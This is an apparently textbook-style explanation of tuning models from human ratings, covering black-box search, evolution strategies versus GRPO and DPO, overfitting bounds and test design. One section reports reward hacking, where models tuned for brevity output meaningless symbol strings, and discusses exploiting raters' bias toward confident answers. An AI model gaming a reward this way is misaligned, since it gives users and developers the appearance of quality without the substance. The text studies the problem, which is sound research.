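| Prompt | A few sentences | Anything the model can do when instructed | Small changes in wording can have unpredictable effects |

Changing the prompt is the only option that requires no access to the model's internals, so it works even for models the developer can use only through an online service. But most numerical search methods assume that small changes have small effects, and there is no obvious way to measure the size of a change from one word to another.

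### Asking for a candidate and reporting its score

Videau and colleagues used Nevergrad, a software library whose search methods all share the same loop:

1. Initialise. The developer specifies the adjustable parameters, the number of scores available and how many candidates can run at once.
2. Ask. The search program proposes a setting.
3. Score. The developer runs the model with that setting and obtains a score, from a formula or from people.
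4. Tell. The developer gives the score to the program, which uses it to choose later proposals.
5. Recommend. When the scores run out, the program returns its best guess.

The search program doesn't need any information about what the parameters do. The simplest evolutionary method, called (1+1), keeps one setting of the parameters, makes a randomly altered copy, and switches to the copy if it scores at least as well. Another method, CMA-ES, draws a group of candidates from a bell curve, moves the curve's centre towards the better ones, and adjusts how widely it varies each parameter. The full version also tracks how every pair of parameters should vary together, which takes 524,800 numbers for 1,024 parameters. A simplified version, Diagonal CMA, leaves out the pairs and needs only 1,024 numbers.

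When scores are noisy, the highest is partly luck, so some search methods recommend the centre of a promising region instead of the setting that scored highest. In the game-playing experiment described below, a method called TBPSA explored so widely that its score during the search was 2.40, the lowest of 11 methods. But the setting it recommended scored 3.68 in the final test, the fourth highest.

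AfterLearnER runs this loop one or more times. For each run, it randomly picks a search method and how many scores to use from lists supplied by the developer, then saves the recommended setting. After all the runs, it returns the saved setting with the best objective on the validation data. By default, there is one run and one method, NGOpt, which chooses a suitable algorithm based on the number of scores and the number and type of parameters.

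Scoring several candidates at once saves time, but the program has less to learn from because it must propose new candidates before it has the scores of those still in progress. This may still be worthwhile for human ratings, since 20 people can rate 20 candidates in the time one person needs to rate one.

### A Doom player and a program translator

Videau and colleagues tested the output-layer approach on a program that other researchers had trained to play the shooting game Doom against 10 computer-controlled opponents. The retrofit multiplied each of the program's 35 outputs by e^r, where r is an adjustable number. An output is unchanged at r = 0 but grows by a factor of 2.72 at r = 1, so some versions used e^(0.1r) or e^(0.01r) to make the search take smaller steps. The objective was kills per death, which has no useful slope and depends on whole matches.

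Match results vary by chance, so the researchers gave the search an average of the last eight scores. If the noise in each score is independent, averaging reduces it by a factor of √8, or about 2.8. However, the eight scores come from successive candidates, so a candidate that is 0.8 better than the previous seven raises the average by only 0.1. Scoring each candidate eight times would avoid this, but would take eight times as many matches. A developer collecting human ratings must also choose between averaging across candidates and collecting more ratings for each one.

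The researchers tested the retrofitted players against 10 opponents and against 20:

| Opponents | Original, kills per death | Number of retrofits | Lowest | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3.61 | 11 | 3.59 | 3.65 | 3.72 |
| 10 | 3.31 | 5 | 3.33 | 3.39 | 3.45 |

Fifteen of the 16 retrofits scored higher than the original. The other, which used 10,880 scores, scored lower, at 3.589. The average gains were small, at about 1% against 20 opponents and 2.5% against 10. Using more scores did not reliably improve the results. Against 20 opponents, the smallest search, with 4,500 scores, gave the best result. Against 10, the largest search, with 51,500 scores, came fourth out of five.

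The published results don't include a margin of error for these tests, although the pattern looks convincing. All retrofits with the same number of opponents are also compared with the same measurement of the original player. If that measurement was slightly low by chance, they would all look better than they are.

The program translator converts functions between C++, Java and Python. Videau and colleagues searched over its 1,024 rescaling factors using up to 1,000 scores. One objective was BLEU, and another was the share of translated programs that gave the right output. Every search method they tried improved on the original, and Diagonal CMA was often the best. They report the gains only as curves, each averaged over three runs.

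Neither experiment used human ratings, but the researchers suggest that the same search could optimise the elegance of the translated code, which programmers would have to judge.

### Following a gradient when the score has none

Gradient descent can still be used when the score is not differentiable. The program translator gives each possible next token a probability, and these probabilities change smoothly with the weights even though the test result doesn't. A policy gradient method combines the gradients of these probabilities with the test results to update the weights.

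Suppose a model gives answer y with probability π_θ(y), and the answer receives score R(y). The average score is

J(θ) = Σ_y π_θ(y) · R(y)

Changing the weights changes how often the model gives each answer, but not the score of a given answer. The gradient therefore falls only on the probabilities:

∇J(θ) = Σ_y R(y) · ∇π_θ(y)

This sum covers every possible answer, far too many to score. But the derivative of a logarithm is ∇log π = ∇π/π, so ∇π can be replaced by π · ∇log π:

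∇J(θ) = Σ_y π_θ(y) · R(y) · ∇log π_θ(y) = E[ R(y) · ∇log π_θ(y) ]

The result is an average over the model's own answers, so a developer can estimate it by sampling some answers, asking people to score them, multiplying each score by the gradient of that answer's log-probability, and averaging the products.

Take a model with one weight θ and two answers. It gives answer A with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)) and answer B otherwise. At θ = 0, both have probability 0.5. The slope of log p is 1 − p, or 0.5, and the slope of log(1 − p) is −p, or −0.5. If people give A a score of 1 and B a score of 0, the policy gradient is

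0.5 · 1 · 0.5 + 0.5 · 0 · (−0.5) = 0.25

Raising θ slightly therefore raises the average score at a rate of 0.25. A direct calculation gives the same answer, because the average score is p, and its slope with respect to θ is p(1 − p) = 0.25.

A single sample gives a noisy estimate, either 0.5 or 0 in this example. Subtracting the average score of 0.5 from each score removes the noise here. Answer A then contributes 0.5 · 0.5 and answer B contributes (−0.5) · (−0.5), so every sample gives 0.25. The subtraction does not bias the estimate, because the slopes of the log-probabilities average to zero. Real models have many answers and raters who disagree, so some noise remains.

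Ronald Williams published the basic version of this method, REINFORCE, in 1992. A widely used descendant, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), samples several answers to the same prompt, then subtracts the group's average from each answer's score and divides by the group's standard deviation. If one answer out of four scores 1 and the others score 0, the first gets +1.73 and the others get −0.58 each. GRPO also limits how much a single update can change the probabilities.

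Direct preference optimisation uses stored choices between pairs of answers instead of scores. If people preferred answer w to answer l, it minimises

−log s( β · [ log(π_θ(w)/π₀(w)) − log(π_θ(l)/π₀(l)) ] )

where π₀ is the original model, β controls how strongly the method resists moving away from it, and s is the S-shaped curve s(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). This is the Bradley–Terry model again, with each answer's score replaced by how much the new model favours it compared with the original. The human choice only determines which answer is w, so the formula is differentiable. But the method needs the probabilities of individual answers, so it can't directly use one rating of a whole system.

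A third option is to use a neural network to predict ratings and follow its gradient. If the model generates images, backpropagation can carry the gradient from the predicted rating through the image to the model's weights or latent input. Each prediction gives a slope for every parameter, which is much more information than a single number. But choosing a text token is not differentiable, so developers usually use a policy gradient for text.

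Videau and colleagues' case for black-box search is weaker for a language model than for, say, their speech synthesiser. A developer can get probabilities and gradients from a language model even when its users give only a verdict, but may not be able to run backpropagation through all of the synthesiser, because it is a chain of programs.

### An evolution strategy, one update at a time

An evolution strategy applies the same mathematics to random parameters instead of random answers. It adds bell-curve noise ε, scaled by a small number σ, to the parameters θ and scores each altered model. If F is the score of a model, then

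∇E[ F(θ + σε) ] = (1/σ) · E[ F(θ + σε) · ε ]

The factor ε/σ is the gradient of the noise distribution's log-probability with respect to its mean, so it takes the place of ∇log π in the policy gradient. The formula uses only the model's score, so the model can be a black box.

The left side is the gradient of the average score of models near θ, not of the score of θ alone. Averaging gives a slope to objectives that change in jumps, such as the failure count in the depth example. The closer an estimate is to the threshold, the more often random perturbations push it across, so the average failure count changes gradually.

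Suppose a search tries four perturbations of one parameter. It standardises the four scores by subtracting their mean, 0.5875, and dividing by their standard deviation, 0.0259 (calculated by dividing by four, not three). Each standardised score z is then multiplied by its perturbation:

| Perturbation ε | Score | Standardised score z | z · ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 0.62 | 1.257 | 1.257 |
| −1 | 0.55 | −1.450 | 1.450 |
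| +0.5 | 0.60 | 0.483 | 0.242 |
| −0.5 | 0.58 | −0.290 | 0.145 |

The average of the last column is 0.77. With a learning rate of 0.1, the parameter rises by 0.077. Both positive perturbations scored above average and both negative ones below, so all four contribute to the increase. With many parameters, each gets its own random perturbation, but all parameters in a candidate share the same score.

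Rating noise can reverse this update. Suppose the four scores are the true shares of satisfied users, but the developer estimates each from 50 yes-or-no ratings. The standard deviation of each estimate is then about 0.07, much larger than the differences between the candidates, and the update goes in the wrong direction about 23% of the time. With 400 ratings per candidate, this falls to about 2%. Such errors partly cancel over many updates. The developer can't tell from the standardised scores whether the candidates differ in quality or only by luck, because standardising gives the scores the same spread in both cases.

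### Thirty perturbations of a language model

Qiu and colleagues used evolution strategies to tune all the weights of language models with up to 14 billion weights, which researchers had long assumed could not be done. Their main test used only 30 perturbations per update, while earlier searches had used populations of 10,000 or more for networks with at most a few million weights. To save memory, they stored only the random seed of each perturbation and recreated the perturbation when needed.

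Their main test was Countdown, in which a model has to combine given numbers into an arithmetic expression that equals a target. A computer can check the answer. The revised version of the paper compares the evolution strategy with five reinforcement-learning setups, all variants of GRPO or PPO, an older policy-gradient method. The figures are percentages of correct answers:

| Model | Original | Best reinforcement-learning run | Evolution strategy |
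|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-0.5B | 0.1 | 13.5 | 14.4 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 0.7 | 31.0 | 37.3 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 10.0 | 43.8 | 60.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 31.2 | 57.5 | 66.8 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.4 | 14.9 | 16.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3.2 | 47.8 | 51.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.1 | 51.3 | 61.2 |

The evolution strategy beat reinforcement learning on all seven models with the same settings each time, while the researchers tuned the settings of each reinforcement-learning run separately. But the size of its lead depends heavily on which implementation of reinforcement learning it is compared with. For Qwen-2.5-3B, the best run with one implementation of GRPO reached 32.5%. Another implementation and a variant called Dr. GRPO raised this to 43.8%, which cut the lead from 28 points to 17. Qiu and colleagues also compared their models with strong published ones on standard mathematics tests, and they describe those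 results as competitive rather than better.

It's surprising that 30 perturbations are enough. If the score were equally sensitive to all 3 billion weights, an update built from 30 random directions would be almost perpendicular to the true gradient, with a cosine similarity of about 0.0001. Qiu and colleagues suggest that only a few directions may matter for a given task, but leave the explanation to future work.

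Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, worked out what happens in all the other directions. The weights there take a random walk, since the score gives them no consistent guidance. The squared length of the total change should be about

α² · d · T / N

where α is the learning rate, d the number of weights, T the number of updates and N the population size. Their model had about 4 billion weights, and they used α = 0.00075 and N = 30. After 100 updates the formula gives a length of 87, and they measured 87.28. After 400 it gives 173, and they measured 173.00. GRPO moved the weights by only 1.00 and 1.84 at the same stages, so nearly all of the movement under the evolution strategy had little to do with the task.

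### The claim of less reward hacking

Reward hacking is over-optimisation in which a model finds an unintended way to score well. Qiu and colleagues tested for it by tuning Qwen-2.5-7B with an objective that rewarded shorter answers, whether or not they were correct. They ran each setting four times, for 1,000 updates.

GRPO sometimes produced short strings of meaningless symbols when it had little or no penalty for moving away from the original model. A larger penalty prevented this. The evolution strategy did not produce them in any run, even though it had no such penalty. At its best setting it scored 0.919 for brevity with a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.81 from the original model, compared with 0.911 and 1.59 for the highest-scoring GRPO setting. Its results also varied less from run to run.

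The proposed explanation is that an evolution strategy optimises the average score of a neighbourhood of models with similar weights. A trick that works only at one precise setting of the weights raises this average very little. This is plausible for such tricks, but many faults in human ratings can be exploited across the whole neighbourhood. If raters prefer confident answers, every model in it that sounds more confident may score higher, and averaging would not stop the search from exploiting that preference.

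The evidence is also narrow, coming from one model and one very simple objective. The researchers excluded the runs that hacked the reward from GRPO's averages. They did not test whether an evolution strategy is robust to a rating predictor's errors, which matters more to a developer trying to improve satisfaction.

### Replications and disagreements in 2026

Later comparisons confirm that evolution strategies can tune language models, but not that they generally outperform reinforcement learning. Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, used Qiu and colleagues' code to tune two small models on four tasks. GRPO did better in seven of the eight comparisons. It usually led by 3 or 4 points, but with Llama-3.2-1B on Countdown it scored 37.6%, against 15.2% for evolution strategies. With Qwen-2.5-1.5B, their version of GRPO reached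 56.4% on Countdown, far above the 31.0% in the original comparison. The two studies may have measured accuracy differently, but the gap is another sign that the ranking depends on how well researchers implement each method.

Hoy and colleagues got a more favourable result with a newer model, Qwen3-4B. The evolution strategy beat GRPO on three of their four tasks after 100 updates. After 300 updates, it beat GRPO on all four, by 1.5 to 5.2 points.

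Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, gave both methods about the same amount of computation and measured two things: how often a model's first answer was correct, and how often at least one of 32 answers was. Their averages, in percent, were:

| Model | First answer: original | First answer: GRPO | First answer: evolution strategy | Any of 32: original | Any of 32: GRPO | Any of 32: evolution strategy |
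|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 41.0 | 42.9 | 41.5 | 80.2 | 79.9 | 80.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 44.1 | 47.1 | 45.9 | 78.6 | 77.0 | 80.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60.1 | 61.0 | 59.6 | 83.0 | 81.5 | 83.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 47.7 | 52.9 | 49.9 | 77.4 | 78.0 | 78.9 |

GRPO improved the first answer more for every model, while the evolution strategy kept a wider range of successful answers. A chatbot user normally sees one answer, so GRPO's advantage matters more there. Somebody choosing from a screen of 15 pictures may benefit more from variety, although none of these experiments used pictures.

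The studies also disagree about whether evolution strategies damage a model's other abilities. Abdi and colleagues used evolution strategies to train Qwen-2.5-1.5B on Countdown and tracked its score on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning. Countdown performance levelled off after about 200 updates, but the HellaSwag score kept falling and ended about 10% below its best value. With GRPO, the HellaSwag score stayed stable. They attribute the damage to evolution strategies changing the weights much more than GRPO does.

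Ba and colleagues think overfitting to a small training set is a better explanation, because Abdi and colleagues used only 200 examples. In their own experiments, the weights also moved more than 40 times as far as under GRPO, yet performance on other tasks generally held up. When they undid the smallest changes, about 92% of them for Qwen2.5-1.5B, most of the improvement remained. Many of the largest changes were in normalisation layers, which fits the advice to adjust those layers first.

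However, they based part of their evidence for preserved abilities on whether any of 32 attempts succeeded. Qwen2.5-7B's first-answer accuracy fell by up to 1.1 points on four of the five tasks it had not trained on. Hoy and colleagues also found mixed effects after training on four tasks in a row. General knowledge, measured by the MMLU test, fell by 3.7 points under the evolution strategy and rose by 0.8 under GRPO. Instruction-following, which users may notice sooner, rose by 2.2 points under the evolution strategy and fell by 1.3 under GRPO. They too used 200 training examples per task, so their results don't show whether the small training set was the cause. Developers should test abilities that the ratings don't cover, whichever method they use.

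### Pass-or-fail scores and small populations

Human verdicts of "good" or "bad" pose a further problem for evolution strategies, because different candidates often get exactly the same score. Cho and Han (2026), in *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning*, studied this using questions with right and wrong answers. They tried each perturbation in both directions, θ + σε and θ − σε, and used the difference between the two scores. The chance of a tie is roughly

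q ≈ 1 / √( 4πB · p(1 − p)(1 − ρ) )

where B is the number of questions, p the share answered correctly, and ρ the correlation between the two models' successes. For Qwen2.5-1.5B with 16 questions, the formula gives 0.19, and the measured rate was also 0.19. With two pairs of models, the chance that both pairs tie and the update contains no information is only 0.19², or about 4%.

Training with two pairs nevertheless collapsed, and Cho and Han traced the problem to standardisation. With only two score differences, standardising always turns the larger into +1 and the smaller into −1, whether they are 0.01 apart or 0.5, so a trivial difference moves the model as far as an important one. When they used the raw differences instead, accuracy no longer collapsed in any of the six cases tested (three model sizes on two tasks), and it improved in five.

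In Ba and colleagues' setup, by contrast, standardised scores gave better results than raw ones. Population size may explain the difference, since a standard deviation estimated from 30 scores is much steadier than one estimated from two. A developer with few ratings should therefore be wary of standardising across candidates. Standardising each rater's scores to correct for strictness is a separate step.

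Ba and colleagues also found that larger models needed fewer perturbations per update. After 300 updates, using 16 perturbations instead of 64 lowered the average score by 0.035 for a model with 0.5 billion weights but by only 0.003 for one with 3 billion. If the result also holds for human ratings, using fewer perturbations would reduce the cost of collecting them.

That remains to be shown, because computers calculated the scores in all these language-model experiments. Qiu and colleagues also removed one source of randomness by always taking the model's most probable next token, so scores differed only because the weights did. Human ratings would add noise that these tests did not include. The number of candidates is also a problem. Hoy and colleagues ran 100 to 300 updates with 30 perturbations each, which meant scoring 3,000 to 9,000 candidates per task. At 50 human ratings per candidate,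 that would take 150,000 to 450,000 ratings, so most developers would have to use a rating predictor instead.

### Matching the method to the access and ratings available

If a developer can run backpropagation and has ratings of individual answers, a policy gradient or direct preference optimisation is usually the natural choice. Black-box search makes more sense when part of the system is closed or not differentiable, or when people can judge only the system as a whole. The numbers below are rough guides drawn from the experiments and common practice. Some refer to single judgements and others to scores for whole systems.

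| Method | Access needed | Typical number of scores | Tolerance of noisy ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt search | Text input and output | Dozens to hundreds of candidates | Low, unless people rate each prompt on many inputs |
| Random search or (1+1) | Ability to change a few parameters | Dozens to thousands of candidates | Low, because one lucky score can decide which candidate survives |
| Preferential Bayesian optimisation | Ability to change up to a few dozen parameters | Dozens to hundreds of comparisons | Moderate, because its statistical model can allow for inconsistent choices |
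| Diagonal CMA | Ability to change up to about a thousand parameters | Hundreds to thousands of candidates | Moderate, because it combines several candidates per update |
| Evolution strategy on all weights | Ability to change every weight, but no gradients | Thousands of candidates | Unproven with people; many updates average out random noise, but small populations can amplify it |
| Policy gradient | Weights, gradients and output probabilities | Often tens of thousands of judgements or more, usually through a rating predictor | Good for random noise if there are many samples; poor for shared bias |
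| Direct preference optimisation | Weights, gradients and the original model's probabilities | Often thousands of stored choices or more | Moderate for random noise; poor for shared bias |
| Differentiable rating predictor | Gradients of both the model and the predictor | Hundreds to many thousands of ratings to fit the predictor | Fitting averages out some random noise, but the search can exploit the predictor's errors quickly |

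## Limiting overfitting and testing the gain on new people

A search returns the candidate with the best measured score, and that score is usually too high. Part of the score comes from luck, such as generous raters or easy prompts, and disappears when other people use the model. Statisticians call this overfitting. A developer can limit it by restricting the search, but only a test on new people shows how much of the gain is left.

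### The lucky winner among many candidates

Suppose a developer tests 50 candidates, all exactly as good as the original model, which satisfies 60% of users. Each candidate gets 100 yes-or-no ratings, so its measured score has a standard deviation of 4.9 percentage points. On average, the highest of the 50 scores is 2.25 standard deviations, or 11 points, above the true value. The top-scoring candidate therefore appears to satisfy 71% of users, although it actually satisfies 60%.

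Real candidates differ in quality, so part of the winner's lead is usually real. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a formula for the rest. If the errors in the scores are independent, the winner's measured gain exceeds its true gain by an average of

(1 − h²) · σ · κ

where σ is the standard deviation of the measured scores, κ is the average highest value among that many draws from a standard bell curve (2.25 for 50 candidates), and h² is the share of the variance in measured scores that comes from real differences. If the true quality of the 50 candidates has a standard deviation of 2 points, h² is 2²/(2² + 4.9²), or 0.14. The winner then scores 11.9 points above the average candidate, but only 1.7 of those points are real.

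The same thing happens when a search tests one candidate at a time and keeps it only if it beats the current model. If a change makes the model 3 points worse and the measured difference has a standard deviation of 3 points, the change will still look like an improvement about 16% of the time, and in those cases it will appear 1.6 points better on average.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) demonstrates the effect with real votes. Chatbot Arena, a public website, ranks models by applying a version of the Bradley–Terry model to visitors' choices between pairs of answers. In March 2025, the researchers submitted two copies of the model Aya-Vision-8B without telling the site they were the same. One copy scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so a 17-point difference is unsurprising, but a company that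 published only the higher score would have gained four places by luck. The researchers also found that Meta had tested 27 private versions on the site before releasing Llama 4. Some of the benefit of testing so many versions is real, because the versions may differ in quality.

A developer can correct for this by shrinking the winner's lead, for instance by multiplying it by h². *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) reports that correcting scores reduces the inflation but that nearly tied models remain hard to rank. Collecting new ratings for the winner is simpler, because the luck that helped it win doesn't carry over to them.

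### Counting the models a search could return

Videau and colleagues use a counting argument to bound how badly AfterLearnER can overfit. Let δ be the chance that the measured score of one candidate, chosen before anyone sees the data, differs from its true score by more than a tolerance ε. If a developer fixes N candidates in advance and picks the best, the chance that the winner's score is off by more than ε is at most N·δ, because any of the N candidates could have a misleading score.

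A search creates new candidates in response to earlier scores, so it could have reached many more candidates than it actually tested. If it tests a batch of L candidates and continues from the best, the batch has L possible outcomes. Each outcome leads to a different second batch, so two batches have L² possible outcomes and n batches have Lⁿ. A budget of N scores pays for N/L batches, which gives

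risk ≤ L^(N/L) · δ

If the developer divides the same budget among k separate runs, each run has only N/(L·k) batches, but the winner can come from any run:

risk ≤ k · L^(N/(L·k)) · δ

A single run with 40 scores in batches of two multiplies the risk by up to 2²⁰, or about a million. Four runs of 10 scores each multiply it by at most 4 · 2⁵, or 128.

These factors matter less than their size suggests, because δ shrinks exponentially as the data grow. For scores between 0 and 1, averaged over s independent cases, Hoeffding's inequality gives δ ≤ 2e^(−2sε²). To keep the chance of a gap larger than 0.05 under 5%, a developer needs about 740 cases for one candidate fixed in advance, 1,710 for the four short runs, and 3,510 for the single long run.

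Videau and colleagues conclude that larger batches also reduce the risk of overfitting. Their formula supports this only for batches of three or more, as a budget of 12 scores shows:

| Batch size L | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factor L^(12/L) | 64 | 81 | 64 | 36 | 12 |

Moving from batches of two to batches of three makes the bound worse, and batches of four only return it to its value for batches of two. The claim does hold for searches that can also keep their current best candidate when every new one is worse. *Tuning without Peeking* (Labiad, Videau and colleagues, 2026) counts L + 1 outcomes per batch for such a search, and its bound falls with every increase in L.

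A smaller bound doesn't mean a better model. A search that tries 40 candidates in a single batch has a factor of only 40, but it is no better than random search. The bounds describe the worst case, so a search with a larger factor won't necessarily overfit more.

### Two constants in a speech synthesiser

Videau and colleagues tested their advice about separate runs on the speech synthesiser. They searched for its two constants using 75% of a set of recordings and measured the word error rate on the remaining 25%. The original error rate was 7.84%. The table gives the average relative improvement on the test recordings:

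| Number of runs | 2 scores per run | 10 scores per run | 40 scores per run | 80 scores per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.5% | 3.6% | 1.4% | 3.8% |
| 4 | 6.8% | 4.4% | 1.2% | 5.9% |
| 5 | 7.9% | 5.1% | 0.5% | |
| 6 | 7.3% | 5.2% | | |
| 7 | 9.5% | 5.7% | | |
| 8 | 9.9% | | | |

Eight runs of two trials each used 16 scores in total and lowered the error rate to 7.07%, an improvement of 9.9%. Five runs of 40 trials each used 200 scores and improved the error rate by 0.5%.

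Videau and colleagues see this as evidence that many short runs reduce overfitting. However, runs of 80 did better than runs of 40, even though their bound is far larger. The published results also leave out the error rates on the recordings used for the search. Long runs that overfitted would do well on those recordings and badly on new ones, whereas long runs that settled early on a poor setting would do badly on both. Eight runs of two amount to trying 16 nearly random settings, which may simply be a good way to explore two constants.

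Results also varied between repeats of the same search. The eight-run search lowered the error rate by 0.77 percentage points on average, with a standard deviation of 0.34. Seven runs of 10 lowered it by 0.44 points, but with a standard deviation of 0.08, so a developer who can search only once might prefer them. Five runs of 40 lowered the error rate by 0.04 points on average, with a standard deviation of 0.15. If those results follow a bell curve, about 40% of such searches would make the synthesiser worse.

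The same speech recogniser scored the settings in both the search and the test, so testing on new recordings can show if a setting suits only the old recordings, but not if it suits only this recogniser. Stronger noise removal, for example, might make words easier for the recogniser to identify but make the voice less pleasant, and no listeners judged whether the speech had improved. The best average gain was about one fewer wrong word in 130.

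### Keeping only the result of each comparison

Labiad and colleagues, a team that includes four of the AfterLearnER researchers, built a method for language models around the same counting argument. They call it BBoxER, for Black-Box Evolutionary Retrofitting. In its simplest form, it works as follows:

1. The search program proposes a changed model.
2. The developer compares it with the best model so far on the whole dataset.
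3. The program learns which of the two won, but not their scores or their answers.
4. After b comparisons, the program returns its recommended model.

Once the developer has fixed the program's random seed, the results of the b comparisons determine the final model. Each result has two possible values, so the search can return at most 2^b different models, however many parameters it changes. After 150 comparisons, the model has received at most 150 bits from the data, about as much as 19 characters of plain text, so it can memorise few of the peculiarities of thousands of examples.

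The limit on b follows from multiplying Hoeffding's bound by the number of possible models. To keep the risk of a gap larger than ε below d, the developer needs

2^b · 2e^(−2sε²) ≤ d

Taking logarithms gives

b·ln 2 + ln 2 − 2sε² ≤ ln d

and therefore

b ≤ (ln d + 2sε²)/ln 2 − 1

With d = 0.05 and ε = 0.05, a dataset of 1,000 cases allows one comparison and a dataset of 10,000 allows 66. Each additional comparison needs another 139 cases. Splitting the search into three separate runs raises the limit for 10,000 cases from 66 comparisons to 195, because the number of possible models after b comparisons falls from 2^b to 3 · 2^(b/3).

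Labiad and colleagues tested BBoxER mainly on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems with 7,473 for training and 1,319 for testing. They put the safe limit for this dataset at 100 to 150 comparisons, whereas the formula above gives 48. Their limit is higher because their worked examples accept a 50% risk instead of 5% and use a different inequality, which gives a higher limit when results vary little. They assume a standard deviation of 0.3, which fits a model that is right 90% of the time. One of their models was right 55% of the time, which implies a standard deviation of 0.5. For that model, even with a 50% risk and a tolerance of 6 points, the limit falls to about 75 comparisons.

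### Mathematics problems of the same kind and of other kinds

In their main experiment, Labiad and colleagues adjusted the normalisation layers of three language models, using 300 candidates per search and five repeats. They used Diagonal CMA, which ranks several candidates at a time and so may extract more information from the data than simple comparisons would. GSM+ contains trickier versions of GSM8K problems, and MATH500 contains harder problems from another collection. The figures are percentages of correct answers before and after retrofitting:

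| Model | GSM8K | GSM+ | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.0 → 56.7 | 36.5 → 37.9 | 20.2 → 20.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 77.3 → 78.6 | 54.4 → 55.3 | 37.6 → 37.6 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct | 80.0 → 83.6 | 62.3 → 61.9 | 41.0 → 41.3 |

All three models improved on new GSM8K problems, so the search did more than fit the answers to its training problems. But the model with the largest gain on GSM8K did slightly worse on GSM+. A test on new prompts of the same kind can therefore overstate how much a retrofit helps on slightly different prompts.

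Other settings gave larger but less certain gains. A single experiment used 300 scores across three separate runs to adjust the attention layers, which control how the model combines information from different tokens. The retrofit gained 7.1 points on GSM8K and 5.0 on GSM+, but lost 0.9 on SVAMP, a set of simpler problems. An earlier experiment that adjusted only the first attention layer lost 2.1 points on SVAMP.

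Labiad and colleagues also tried longer searches, with 7,500 more problems added to the training data. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's accuracy on GSM8K peaked at 78.7% after 750 candidates and fell to 77.8% after 1,200, while the version without instruction tuning was still improving. They describe the decline as overfitting, but it amounts to only 12 test questions in one search, so it could also be chance.

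In all of BBoxER's experiments, a computer marked the answers and no real users took part. Labiad and colleagues propose getting the comparisons from A/B tests, in which a company shows different versions of a product to different users, but they have not yet run any.

### False votes and shared mistakes

If users did supply the comparisons, some might vote dishonestly. Labiad and colleagues consider a search with b comparisons, each decided by a majority of s voters, in which an attacker can change m votes each time. The attacker can reverse a result only if the honest count is within m votes of a tie. They put the chance that the attack changes the final model at no more than

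b(2m + 1)/√(2πs)

The bound given by this formula should be twice as large. The formula assumes that each of the 2m + 1 vote counts close enough to a tie has a probability of at most 1/√(2πs). If 100 voters choose at random, that limit is 4%, but the probability of an exact tie is 8%.

With the correction, one false vote in each of 10 comparisons has at most a 24% chance of changing the result if 10,000 people vote each time, and at most a 2.4% chance if a million do. The real risk is much lower when most comparisons have a clear winner. But for an attacker with 1,000 false accounts, this upper bound exceeds 100% even with a million voters, so it offers no guarantee.

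These bounds limit the difference between a candidate's score in the search and its score on new cases of the same kind, measured the same way, so none of them protects against a badly chosen objective. If raters share a bias towards confident answers, the bounds still hold for a candidate that scores well because of that bias.

The bounds also assume the cases are independent. If 20 people give 500 ratings each, the developer has 10,000 ratings but knows the tastes of only 20 people. Collecting enough independent ratings would be expensive, because people have to judge every new candidate. At 10,000 people per comparison, a search with 66 comparisons would need 660,000 judgements.

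A developer can usually save ratings by accepting that the search scores are too high and testing the final candidate on new people. The developer chooses that candidate before seeing the new ratings, so the factor for the number of possible models falls to one.

### Running the final test

The test should resemble the model's actual use as closely as possible. The developer should:

1. **Freeze both versions.** Save the original model and one retrofitted model, with all their settings, and leave them unchanged until the test is over. If several candidates are still in contention, choose between them beforehand using a separate round of ratings.
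2. **Write down the analysis.** Record the question for raters, the main result, the number of people, the treatment of ties and the smallest gain worth having. A developer who decides these afterwards can easily pick the analysis that favours the new model.
3. **Recruit new raters.** Choose them from the people who will use the model. Exclude anyone who rated candidates during the search or worked on the model.
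4. **Collect new prompts.** Take them from real use and remove close copies of prompts from the search. Include some kinds of prompts that the search didn't cover.
5. **Keep every output.** Run both versions on the same prompts and include outputs that are empty or broken, because users will receive those too.
6. **Randomise and hide the versions.** If each person sees one version, assign it at random. If each person sees both, randomise which comes first or appears on the left. Neither the raters nor the staff who deal with them should know which version is which.
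7. **Record ties and dropouts.** Report how many people had no preference or gave up, alongside the wins and losses.
8. **Analyse the results once.** Wait until the planned number of people have answered. A developer who checks for a significant difference at five evenly spaced points, and stops at the first one, raises the chance of a false alarm from 5% to about 14%.

AfterLearnER's tests on cat pictures followed several of these steps. They hid which version made each picture, randomised the positions and used new random seeds, but one test left ties out of the success rate.

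Each group of new people can provide only one clean test. If the retrofit fails and the developer adjusts it and tries again on the same people and prompts, the developer is using the test results to choose the model. Testing each attempt on a new group doesn't fully solve the problem if the developer reports only the successes. If 20 useless candidates are each tested on a new group, using a two-sided test at the 5% level, there is a 40% chance that at least one will appear significantly better than the original.

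### How many people to ask

The number of people depends mainly on how small a gain the developer wants to detect. If each person rates one version as satisfactory or not, the number needed for each version is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)]/(q − p)²

where p and q are the true shares of satisfied users for the two versions. The 1.96 limits the chance of finding a difference between equally good versions to 5%. The 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of the stated size, which statisticians call 80% power.

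| Satisfied users | People per version |
|---|---|
| 60% against 62% | 9,330 |
| 60% against 65% | 1,470 |
| 60% against 70% | 350 |

If the test with 1,470 people per version measures exactly 60% and 65%, the 95% confidence interval for the gain runs from 1.5 to 8.5 points. The developer can be fairly sure that the retrofit helped, but can't be sure how much it helped.

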